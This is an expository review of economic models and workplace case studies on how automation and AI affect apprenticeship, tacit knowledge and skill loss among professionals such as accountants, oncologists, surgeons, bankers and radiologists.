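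A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained worker produces 1 unit a year, people discount future income at rate *r*, and the junior works unpaid until year *T*. She will quit early if she can already earn more elsewhere than she would gain by waiting, so by year *t* the senior can safely have taught her only enough to produce *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)). Her discounted output during training is then worth *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) to the senior. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and she then starts at 1/*e* of a trained worker's output. A program that replaces only work below this starting point leaves the training unchanged, but a better program forces training to start at a higher level and finish sooner.

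In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Rayo says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", but that AI also raises the value of what they can learn. The model doesn't determine which effect will be larger in a given profession. Finding out requires measuring what trained people produce with AI and comparing it to what AI produces alone.

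In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out that Garicano and Rayo's model contains no externality, because it depends only on what the training is worth to the senior and the junior. In Afrouzi and Blanco's model, the problem remains even if juniors can accept lower pay, because skills are useful throughout an industry and no single junior can offer a pay cut large enough to change how much a firm automates.

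If on-the-job learning is important enough, an industry can settle into either of two states. In the good state, juniors are cheap to employ, so firms leave them many tasks and they learn quickly. They become skilled managers, who use the technology to create new tasks for the next juniors. In the bad state, juniors are expensive, firms automate most of their tasks, and few people learn. Cheaper technology speeds up learning in the good state and pushes it towards zero in the bad one. A general tax on AI could therefore backfire, since it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising the work of creating them.

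### Who learns from whom

Novices' training can get worse even if they all keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working for an expert and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert runs one project, which needs a fixed number of novices.

Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project needs four novices. The best 25 experts then hire all the novices, and the whole next generation learns from the top quarter. If machines reduce that number to two, the best 50 experts hire all the novices, and half the novices learn from people outside the top quarter. Output rises immediately, because the machines are more productive and more experts can run projects. But the next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and so are the people it trains.

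In the long run, output in the model grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^*θ* each period, where *N* is the number of tasks in a project, *I* is the number machines do, and *θ* measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. For his charts, Ide sets *θ* at 0.5 and assumes automation reduces *N* − *I* from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth then falls from about 30% to about 10% per period. Output jumps by 68% at first, but three periods later it is just below where it would have been without the new machines.

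Those values are illustrative. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Ide also roughly estimated that automating 5% to 30% of entry-level tasks would lower annual US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. He said the estimate was neither a calibration nor a forecast, and it left out any new junior jobs that AI might create.

The best experts cut novice positions that are worth more to the novices than to the experts. Novices would pay to keep these positions, but they cannot borrow against future earnings and their wages cannot fall below zero. The slowdown in growth also depends on each expert running only one project. When Ide relaxes this assumption, machines can free enough of the best experts' time for them to run more projects and take on more novices, which reverses the result. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that it doesn't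 track where the displaced juniors go.

Skill can also become scarcer without any market failure. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model young people choosing between a career that rewards experience and a job that doesn't. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Because people prefer income sooner, this makes the career less attractive even if the later gain equals the early loss. Fewer people enter it, and eventually there are fewer experienced workers. If the automation saves firms little money, long-run output falls too. Yet any policy that prevented the fall would hurt somebody, such as today's seniors, who receive the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay.

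### Knowledge that people share

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a community learns, leaving out employers and training contracts. Good decisions require general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to know how bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. When she studies her options, she learns about both and adds a little to what her community knows. This addition is another externality because nobody pays her for it.

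An AI system that gives a person accurate personal advice removes much of their reason to study. Their decisions improve at first, but if everyone studies less, the community's general knowledge shrinks. Because general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation work best together, studying one's own situation then becomes even less useful, and people study less still.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort when its benefits fall, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If effort is elastic enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero, whatever its starting level. A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, this implies a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.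 In the model, better ways of pooling human knowledge also protect against collapse, without such a drawback.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The first objection is serious because nobody can tell whether a given field is at risk without that measurement. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second with an extension in which AI generates knowledge of its own but cannot fully replace human effort. In that version, general knowledge falls to a low level instead of disappearing. That level depends on how much AI can discover, and their example of AI in protein design suggests it can discover a good deal. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

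The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But programmers who post less may still know as much as before.

### How firms, workers and schools could adjust

All these models hold fixed some arrangements that people could change. Ide acknowledges that training contracts in his model do not adapt to the technology. Juniors could agree to repay their employer by accepting lower wages after training, though this would be costly for them and hard to enforce if they can quit. Rival firms could share the cost of training, which would make poaching matter less. Governments can also contribute, and Garicano notes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training.

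He and Rayo would also like universities to prepare students to be worth more than AI alone as soon as they start work, so that juniors could again exchange work for training. This is more promising for explicit knowledge than for tacit knowledge, which in Ide's account people acquire mainly beside an expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that formal education often lacks the unusual cases people meet on the job. It expects that people will need time to practise separately from paid work, as law students do in mock trials. *The Capability Transfer* suggests reserving some of the work AI cannot yet do for juniors to do unaided. This would lower the quality of current output, though less if firms separated practice from the work they deliver.

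Ide notes that AI could also teach novices by showing them a wide range of examples and guiding them whenever they ask, which would raise *q*. But in his 2025 version, AI assistants that help poorly trained experts perform well also give novices less reason to seek hands-on experience. The same tool could therefore teach novices more per hour of assisted work and lead them to practise less.

### Which data could decide between the models

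Fewer junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI would fit several of these models, so researchers cannot use hiring figures alone to choose between them. Pay by age is more informative. When automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, Autor and Thompson expect the people who remain to earn more, while Asriyan and colleagues expect juniors to earn less and seniors more. In American industries where robots had mainly taken over junior tasks, Asriyan and colleagues found lower employment, an older workforce and a larger pay gap between young and old workers. This fits their model, but the gap could also widen if everyone's pay rose and seniors' pay rose fastest, so researchers would have to look at juniors' pay separately.

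To test Ide's model, researchers would have to follow juniors from firm to firm and record who trained them. The model predicts that juniors who move to less skilled mentors will develop weaker skills, even where the number of entry-level jobs is stable. Research outside automation makes this plausible. Ide cites Oyer's study of economists who entered a weak academic job market, started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

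It would count against Garicano and Rayo's model if training collapsed in professions where graduates with AI produced far more than *e* times as much as a novice who could just outperform the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues' mechanism should reduce shared knowledge even among people whose jobs and mentors haven't changed, and most of all where people pool their knowledge poorly. If Afrouzi and colleagues are right, two similar industries with equally cheap AI could develop in opposite directions. Profits would be a poor warning sign, because firms in their model earn about the same in either state.

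Pay, hiring and profit records show what people earn and produce with their tools, so estimating *q* requires tests of unassisted performance.

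## Workplace case studies that found skill loss

Employers rarely check what their professionals can do without their software. An accounting firm in Finland learned this about its own accountants by accident after 2015, when it withdrew a program they had relied on for years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used interviews to reconstruct what had happened.

### An accounting firm without its software

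The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units does other companies' accounts. Some clients are energy companies with large and complicated holdings of buildings and equipment. The accountants have to calculate depreciation twice, once for the client's accounts and once for its tax return, and the two figures can differ.

In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000. The accountant writes off €20,000 a year in the accounts. For tax, the accountant writes off a quarter of the remaining value each year, which comes to €25,000, then €18,750, then €14,062.50. The total written off for tax is €5,000 higher than in the accounts after one year, €3,750 higher after two and €2,187.50 lower after three. Somebody has to record that difference every year for every asset, or the books gradually stop matching. Accountants get little practical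 advice on this from the law or the tax office, so they mostly learn it by handling cases.

Before 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures, recorded the gap and produced a report that looked exactly like the official tax form. The program also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed.

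The accountants trusted the program with good reason, since its reports were correct and the tax office had fewer questions than before. But they also gave up the habits that would have maintained their knowledge. The program could explain its calculations at the press of a key, but they rarely used this feature. One accountant attended outside courses and briefed the others. Amy (the names are pseudonyms) often stopped listening to these briefings, because the program would apply any new rule anyway. When the tax office sent a query, her colleague Mary pasted in the program's answer without much thought. The accountants also submitted reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

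In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the program and the main accounting system with a single new system, because they wanted everyone to use the same platform. The managers did not realise how much the old program did, and the accountants could not tell them because they did not fully know either. In their first paper on the case, from 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the people planning the new system left out what they considered a "luxury feature", which was in fact the function that recorded the gap between the accounts and the tax return.

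The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the colleague who had kept up with the rules soon left the firm. Months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the gaps since the change. Amy said that she and her colleagues had not known that the old program recorded them, or that anybody had to. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the errors and produced correct tax reports.

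The accountants then had to relearn the task. They opened old client files in an offline copy of the program and used its figures to work out its method. They studied its manual and the tax rules, consulted colleagues in other departments, and solved sample cases in workshops. The firm sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, made attendance compulsory this time, and had them write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. The accountants had begged for the automatic functions back, but their managers refused at first because they thought accountants should have this knowledge themselves. The firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again.

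### How good the evidence is

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the program's supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers first asked about automation in general and learned of the problem when three accountants said they were struggling. By then the program was no longer in use. Nobody had tested the accountants before or during its use, so they had to judge from memory how much they had once known. Only four of the 16 interviewees had experienced the loss themselves.

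The mismatched balance sheets are better evidence than these recollections because outsiders noticed them, but they could have a cause other than skill loss. The managers had withdrawn a program without listing everything it did, and even a capable accountant might have assumed that the new system still recorded the gaps. Amy admitted that she had not known about the step, which counts against this explanation, at least in her case.

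The two papers differ on how long the accountants used the program. In 2018 the researchers wrote that the firm had used it for "over a decade", but in 2023 they dated its purchase to 2008, which makes seven years of use. The later account rests on more interviews and is probably more accurate. The two durations would give quite different estimates of how fast the skill faded.

The two papers also describe Amy differently. According to the 2018 paper, she had never done this work before the program arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. The 2023 paper describes her as experienced in ordinary cases but not in the finer points, and treats her difficulties as part of the firm's skill erosion. This fits Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' broad definition of skill erosion, which includes knowledge that people were prevented from developing. If the term covers only the loss of skills already mastered,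 Amy is largely a case of missed skill formation, and the evidence for erosion comes mainly from two people: Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, and John, the team leader, who said that "the skills had eroded".

### Why the accountants stopped paying attention

The firm's accountants had explanations, training and a well-informed colleague, and they could have used all three to stay skilled. Bainbridge's argument and the theory of technology dominance explain why people lose skill when they stop practising. They say less about why people neglect such opportunities to keep it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues offer an answer in the form of a causal loop model, a diagram whose arrows show what raises or lowers what. The main loop has five steps:

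1. The task is a burden, so the accountants rely on the program.
2. The program makes no visible mistakes, so they become complacent and assume that all is well.
3. They then pay less attention to what the program is doing, to changes in the rules and to whether the reports are right.
4. As a result, they forget what they knew and fail to learn what has changed.
5. The less they know, the greater the burden of doing the task themselves, so they rely on the program more.

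The researchers call the three kinds of attention in the third step activity awareness, competence maintenance and output assessment.

In models of this type, a loop reinforces itself if it contains an even number of links in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. This loop contains two, because complacency reduces attention and skill reduces the burden, so an increase in reliance eventually causes a further increase. People can also reduce the burden by doing the task attentively until they are good at it, but that takes a long time, while the program reduces the burden immediately.

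A similar loop involved the firm's managers. The program freed the accountants for other work and the firm's performance improved, so the managers saw no need to require training. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses, but never assessed the accountants' knowledge of fixed assets.

The model helps explain how a program that offers good explanations can still leave its users ignorant. The explanations may even have made matters worse, since the accountants felt safer relying on a program whose reasoning they could look up. Zuboff's informating and the explanations that Arnold and Sutton tested can teach workers only if they pay attention, and nobody at AccComp had to read the explanations that were available.

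The fifth step is the least convincing. While the program was running, nobody did the task by hand, so nobody would have noticed it getting harder. Growing trust is enough to explain why the accountants relied on the program more and more. Their loss of skill probably made them want the program more only after 2015, when they pleaded to have its functions back.

The case cannot confirm the model either, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built the model from that case. They presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it clear and relevant to their own work. This suggests that practitioners recognise the problem, but it does not test the causes. A study could test them by recording how often users of a program open its explanations or correct its output, and checking whether those who do so least also perform worst without the program.

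### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

The accountants did not notice that they had lost skill until their program was gone, but some cancer specialists believed their skills were fading while they were still using their own program.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied the first year of an AI system at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system proposes radiation treatment plans, which must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy organs, and staff review and adjust them. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge of treatment), 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops. They also watched staff use the system in 52 sessions, asking them to think aloud.

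Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but within months some staff were uneasy. A senior oncologist, who used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan and now did so less often, said, "My intuition is rusting." Ehsan and colleagues took the term "intuition rust" from this remark to describe the gradual dulling of expert judgement. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect.

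Such intuition is tacit knowledge, so neither the oncologist nor the researchers could easily check whether it had declined. If he sensed less often that something was wrong with a plan, he may have lost some judgement, or the plans may have been better.

The researchers observed that one dosimetrist, who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. This is direct evidence that she practised less, but not that she had become less skilled.

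Nearly all the evidence of lost skill was self-reported. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. The closest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of dosimetrists" made a plan without AI. They completed it, but according to Ehsan and colleagues it took them longer than it used to. The researchers give no times for the exercise and no earlier measurement for comparison, so their description of the result as "demonstrable deskilling" is too strong.

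Other features of the study make the reports harder to interpret. Partway through, the researchers added a display that showed which colleagues had changed earlier plans, when and why, and some participants said it sharpened their manual skills. Staff also discussed their fears about deskilling together in the workshops, so their accounts were not independent. They also had a stake in the findings, because one team used its records of the AI's limitations to resist a staff cut. An oncologist cited 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed and staff had caught in a single month. This was a good argument for keeping the staff, but it also suggests that they could still check the AI's work. The paper also attributes quotations to physicists numbered 13 and 14, although it lists only twelve.

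The study is more useful as evidence of who might be at risk. A veteran oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted the system even in complex cases. A few participants took precautions. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and a physicist had his team guess the AI's plan before running it, with a free coffee for the closest guess. Bainbridge had recommended regular manual practice for plant operators, but these specialists had to organise their own.

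### Surgical trainees who had to learn in the shadows

A tool can deprive beginners of practice without making any decisions. In robotic surgery, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the operation without the hands-on help that trainees used to provide.

Matt Beane, a researcher at UC Santa Barbara, studied how robotic surgery affects training. *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines two years of observation of robotic and traditional surgery at five sites with interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned as expected, by gradually taking on more of the operation. In robotic surgery they had a much smaller role. They had to wait for the senior surgeon to hand over the controls and could lose them again at any moment. In an article by Beane that Medical Xpress (2018) republished, one trainee compared this to being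 a child made to wear a dunce cap, and said that trainees at an open operation still had work to do.

Beane told UC Santa Barbara's news service that surgical residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". Taken literally, that means *p*, the share of full practice in the rule given earlier, is between 0.05 and 0.1. If watching taught nothing, a newcomer who would have reached a skill of 41 after five years of full practice would reach only 2 to 4. Watching surely teaches something, so these figures estimate only the skill gained from hands-on practice.

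Only a minority of the trainees became competent. They did so through what Beane calls "shadow learning", three practices that went against the norms or policies of their profession:

- They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training.
- They rehearsed in abstract ways, such as with simulators and videos, although the profession valued realistic practice.
- They operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, although the rules called for more.

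The hospitals neither punished nor forbade any of this. The other trainees struggled, but they too could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished their residencies. A hospital that relied on their qualifications would not have known they lacked the skill.

Shadow learning also had drawbacks for the profession. The surgeons who succeeded were very narrowly specialised, and the supply of experts fell behind fast-rising demand. American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012. Ide's economic model predicts a similar problem, but there it arises because some novices learn from less able experts.

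This is stronger evidence than the accounting case because the comparison with open surgery gives some idea of how trainees learn without the tool. It is evidence that trainees fail to develop skill, and it does not cover skill loss among experienced surgeons. The problem may also be partly temporary. Beane's 2017 thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, from which the article grew, suggests that this kind of rule-bending matters most in the first ten to twenty years after a major technical change. Hospitals may eventually find approved ways to teach robotic surgery, such as guaranteeing trainees console time.

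### Investment bankers who shared the work differently

Whether juniors learn also depends on how their seniors divide the work. In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) reports on two years of observation in four groups at an investment bank, all of which used software to analyse financial data.

In some groups, the junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only the senior bankers interpreted the results. For example, a junior might enter a company's forecasts, obtain a valuation and pass it on without having to decide whether it was plausible. In other groups, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors commented on their reasoning and choices.

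Where only the seniors interpreted, bankers at both levels routinely "black boxed" the software, trusting its calculations without understanding them. Where juniors and seniors interpreted together, they were aware of the software's algorithms and understood how these could affect an analysis. Anthony found that black boxing influenced the bankers' analyses, held back the juniors' expertise and affected their careers.

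This fits Sutton and colleagues' prediction that juniors learn less when a firm splits a task into fragments. It also suggests that employers could keep the software and let juniors help interpret its results. But Anthony studied only four groups, and cannot rule out that other differences between them, such as the kind of deals they handled or the people they hired, explain the result.

The study also provides limited evidence about the senior bankers' skill, because a senior who does not understand how a program reaches a valuation may still be very good at judging whether the valuation makes sense. Anthony's evidence of harm to expertise concerns the juniors, who never got to develop that judgement.

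This research comes from Anthony's (2018) dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*. In a separate essay in the dissertation, Anthony found that a group's use of its technology changed when people left. AccComp likewise discovered how much depended on one accountant only after that person had left.

### Loan consultants who lost a decision

Professionals can lose an important part of their role without any evidence that they have lost a skill. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a banking group with about 135,000 employees that had automated its decisions on private loans of up to $100,000. They interviewed 53 of its employees and managers, and 11 people at the company that supplied the AI system.

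The bank's consultants used to decide on these loans themselves. The supplier first gave them a program that recommended a decision, which they could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017 approves or rejects the loan and sets its terms. A consultant enters the customer's details and tells the customer the result, but cannot change it and has no information about how the system reached it. The consultant must still justify the decision to the customer, according to the University of Passau, where two of the researchers worked.

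This deskills the work, at least for small loans, because the job no longer requires judging whether a borrower will repay. The bank bought the system partly because it had too few qualified consultants and too many less skilled service staff, which fits Braverman's account of deskilling.

Strich and colleagues studied how the system affected the consultants' professional role identity, which is how people answer "Who am I?" and "What do I do?" as members of a profession. They did not set out to measure skill. The supplier's former chief executive recalled the change as "dramatic" for consultants, who had defined themselves by their power to decide on loans. The researchers identify seven ways employees tried to strengthen or protect their identity.

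Consultants who no longer assess small borrowers may well become worse at it, but the study does not test this. Those who still decide on larger loans may get enough practice to stay competent. It is also unclear how good the consultants' judgement was to begin with, since the bank blamed its high rate of defaults on their inconsistent and subjective decisions. If the bank was right, some of what they lost was the authority to decide, not the ability to decide well. Braverman's followers, who equated skill with control, would call that a loss of skill too.

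The accountants in Finland, by contrast, were happier with their work after the program arrived, and they lost knowledge without noticing. Researchers therefore cannot judge skill loss by how distressed or satisfied professionals are.

### From single cases to rates

One good case is enough to refute the claim that professionals always keep a skill they have mastered, and Sue and John's experience probably does so, even without test scores. Interviews and observation can also reveal causes that a test would miss. A 2016 test of AccComp's accountants might have shown that they could not do the work, but not that they had stopped listening in training because the program would handle any new rules.

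The number of such cases is weak evidence of how common skill loss is. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concentrated on AccComp's fixed-asset work because the accountants there were struggling. If the accountants had been coping well, the researchers would have had less reason to return, so published cases may overrepresent loss. But firms do not like to reveal that their experts have become less competent, and most never expose the loss by withdrawing the software. Published cases may therefore miss many losses, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

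The size of the loss is equally uncertain, because none of these studies measured professionals' unassisted performance before they started using the tool. The most concrete indication is that AccComp's accountants were still improving about two years after they lost their program. But that improvement is an imprecise measure of lost skill, because Sue was recovering old knowledge, Amy was learning much of it for the first time, and both had to catch up with several years of changes in the law.

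In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed comparing similar firms that had all used the same program, including some that had since withdrawn it. If researchers tested how well accountants in both groups worked by hand, they could begin to separate the effects of the program from those of a badly managed withdrawal. They would learn most from firms whose accountants had stayed skilled while using the program, because the differences between those firms and AccComp might show what had protected the accountants' skills.

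## Workplace case studies in which workers kept or rebuilt tacit knowledge

Other researchers have described workers who kept their know-how while machines, scripts and programs took over parts of their jobs. The earliest of these studies appeared a few years after Braverman's book and covered the kind of work he thought employers had already stripped of skill.

### The ethnographies behind the counter-case

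*Know-How on the Job* (1978), by the sociologist Ken Kusterer, describes what workers know in jobs that others call unskilled, such as bank telling and operating machines that make paper cones. Kusterer distinguished the basic knowledge workers need for routine tasks from the supplementary knowledge they need when something interferes with the routine, such as a bad batch of paper, a machine that needs adjusting or an awkward customer. Workers learned much of this supplementary knowledge on the job and from one another.

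Kusterer's work suggests, in answer to Braverman, that a manager's plan never covers everything and that workers learn by filling the gaps. This is a good argument against calling any job unskilled, but a weaker one against deskilling, because a job can require real know-how and still require far less than the job it replaced.

Julian Orr's *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers at customers' offices. Xerox gave them instructions that led step by step from a symptom to a repair, so in principle a technician could fix a copier without understanding it. But copiers often failed in ways the instructions did not cover. Orr, an anthropologist who had worked as a technician himself, found that the technicians dealt with these faults by telling one another stories, over meals and beside broken machines, about what a copier had done, what they had wrongly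 suspected and what the cause turned out to be. In one episode, a copier's error codes were misleading, and a technician and a specialist exchanged stories of similar failures until they reached a diagnosis.

Much of this was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the technicians could put it into words once they had a reason to. Xerox later built a database, Eureka, in which technicians recorded tips for their colleagues. The storytelling depended on time to meet and a steady supply of difficult faults. The technicians would have had fewer stories to tell if the instructions had been right nearly every time.

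Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) compares the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he observed as they began to use identical CT scanners. These machines build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Technologists ran the scanners and radiologists interpreted the images. At the hospital Barley called Suburban, some technologists knew more about CT than most of the radiologists did. They soon made many decisions about how to run a scan and discreetly taught radiologists what the images showed. At the other hospital, Urban, the radiologists had experience with CT and the technologists were beginners. The radiologists gave orders and reversed the technologists' decisions, and the technologists gained independence much more slowly.

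Barley's comparison is evidence against any theory in which a machine has a fixed effect on skill. It is weaker evidence about whether people keep a skill after a machine takes it over, because the scanner gave both departments a new task and people still interpreted the scans.

### Questioning the program's output

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital where radiologists used AI programs that gave their own interpretations. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. In each department, a radiologist first formed an opinion and then looked at the program's result, which came without an explanation. The result usually differed from the radiologist's opinion.

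The lung specialists investigated these disagreements. Their program circled spots on a CT scan that might be nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous. When it circled a spot that a radiologist had passed over, the radiologist zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and looked at the patient's earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". One radiologist examined three spots he had not expected the program to circle, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

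The breast specialists rarely did anything similar. Each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per case. They glanced at the program's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms.

The children's radiologists estimated bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They wanted to understand their program but could not. It reported ages such as 6 years and 4 months, while their textbook had one reference image for each year. When they disagreed with the program, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again.

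Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: how much the program reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. A CT scan can be viewed in many more ways than a single X-ray. With only three departments, the researchers could not tell which reason mattered most. They could largely rule out attitudes, because all three departments welcomed new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the programs in similar ways.

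The order of work may matter more for keeping skill than interrogating the program's output. The radiologists reached their own judgement first, so even those who ignored the program practised on every case, and their *p* stays at 1 in the simple rule of practice and forgetting given earlier. The breast specialists who dismissed the program's marks were therefore probably as well protected against skill erosion as the lung specialists who studied them.

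Interrogation could help by making a radiologist look again at a difficult spot. But the radiologists did not get full feedback on how patients fared, so they often could not learn whether they or the program had been right. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that professionals who routinely accept a program's answers may reproduce its errors over time, which medical writers would call mis-skilling.

The lung specialists also came to want their program. When it failed one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and telephoned the technician, put the case aside while she waited, and then reluctantly wrote her report without the program. She could evidently still make the diagnosis, but nobody checked whether it was as good as one she would have made before she had the program.

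Making a judgment before seeing the program's answer also takes time. In all three departments, even simple cases took longer with the programs because radiologists had to consider a second opinion on each one. Lebovitz and colleagues expect that managers who bought the programs to save time may press for faster readings. Showing radiologists the program's answer first would probably save time but also take away much of their daily practice in judging cases themselves.

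### Redrawing the boundary of the job

Professionals can also keep using their judgement by changing what counts as their work. In *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023) studied mid-sized law and accounting firms in England between 2018 and 2020. They held 34 preliminary interviews and 51 longer ones, and read 876 articles and reports. The firms used programs such as Kira, which flags potentially problematic clauses in contracts, and InFlo, which analyses a company's transactions during an audit.

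The professionals gave up the searching and sorting with little resistance but insisted that judgement remained theirs. One law firm's innovation manager said of the automated work, "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer". The professionals then began offering advice that had previously been too expensive to produce. Accountants could examine all of a client's transactions instead of a sample, and use the patterns to advise the client on how its accounts department worked. One law firm analysed a client's employment disputes and then sold it training for managers to prevent more.

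To do this, the firms needed technologists, the people who ran the programs. Many of them were neither lawyers nor accountants. The firms began bringing them to client meetings, which had been closed to outsiders, and some firms made them partners.

This may well be reskilling. An accountant who advises on all of a client's books probably exercises more judgement than one who checks a sample. But the evidence consists largely of what professionals said about their own importance, and they had an interest in calling the work they gave up trivial and the work they kept irreplaceable. Faulconbridge and colleagues reasonably treat such statements as attempts to defend the profession's territory. A profession can keep its exclusive right to a task even while its members get worse at it.

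*Same Threat, Different Futures*, a sociological study based on 72 interviews, raises the possibility that experts do not all find the same meaning in their profession's specialised analytic work. Some might gladly hand over tasks that their colleagues would defend as central to the job.

The reorganisation could also leave professionals less room for judgement. In some firms, technologists and operating officers gained a say in how professionals worked. A law firm's managing partner described asking lawyers why they had deviated from the protocols used in the last 30 cases. Lawyers may have good reasons for deviating, but those who act on tacit knowledge will sometimes struggle to explain them.

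Juniors in these firms no longer reviewed documents by hand, but they were the first to interpret what the program found. That is better for learning than what Anthony saw in some groups at an investment bank, where only seniors did the interpreting. But a junior who mainly reads the clauses Kira flags sees few ordinary ones, and she needs to know what an ordinary contract looks like to notice a clause the program missed. The study by Faulconbridge and colleagues cannot settle how much juniors learn this way. Its 51 longer interviews were with 18 partners or directors, 17 technologists and IT or operations managers, and 16 other accountants and lawyers, and the list of roles includes no trainees.

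Sometimes senior workers are the ones who have to learn. Beane and Anthony had separately studied what juniors missed in surgery and banking. *Inverted Apprenticeship* (2024), their joint article, examines how senior members of an occupation develop practical expertise with a new technology and preserve their position. Forty years earlier, the radiologists at Barley's Suburban hospital were in a similar situation when they learned about CT images from technologists below them in rank.

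An inverted apprenticeship, in which a senior worker learns from a junior one, can rebuild expertise that a new technology has made obsolete. It can preserve the senior's position without preserving her old skill. A surgeon who learns to use a robot with a resident's help has gained a skill, but she may or may not still operate as well by hand. The resident may also lose practice if the surgeon learns on cases that the resident would otherwise have had.

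### Keeping the exceptions

When a program handles the standard cases, people often keep the right to depart from it. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes a multinational with almost 200,000 employees that introduced a program to help choose its European graduate trainees. More than 10,000 people applied each year for about 100 places. Applicants played computer games designed to measure their abilities and traits, and the program scored them on how closely they resembled the company's top performers. The researchers observed the work for 726 hours over seven months and held 32 formal interviews.

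The company's human resources team wanted a person involved at every step to correct mistakes. It assessed the applicants' video interviews itself because it did not yet trust the program with them. For the games, the team began with a fixed minimum score but later deviated from it. Managers at the final stages also overruled the program's assessments. The data scientists responsible for the program complained that people were using it incorrectly.

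The people who build such systems may also find they need the experts. The same three researchers spent two years with the developers of a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers had meant to rely on data alone, but they alternated between excluding and including the recruiters' expertise and eventually combined it with machine learning. Working on the system also made the developers and recruiters think about how they reached their judgements.

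The developers could not get everything they needed from records, which gives some support to the argument from Polanyi's paradox. But experts who help to improve a program also transfer some of their knowledge to it, so they may be needed less for the next version. *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI in medical imaging, notes that through mutual learning, algorithms come to replicate what people consider valuable. *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (Van den Broek, 2022), a thesis based on three years with a vendor of hiring software and its main client, concludes that the technology standardised work practices as well as adding to what people knew.

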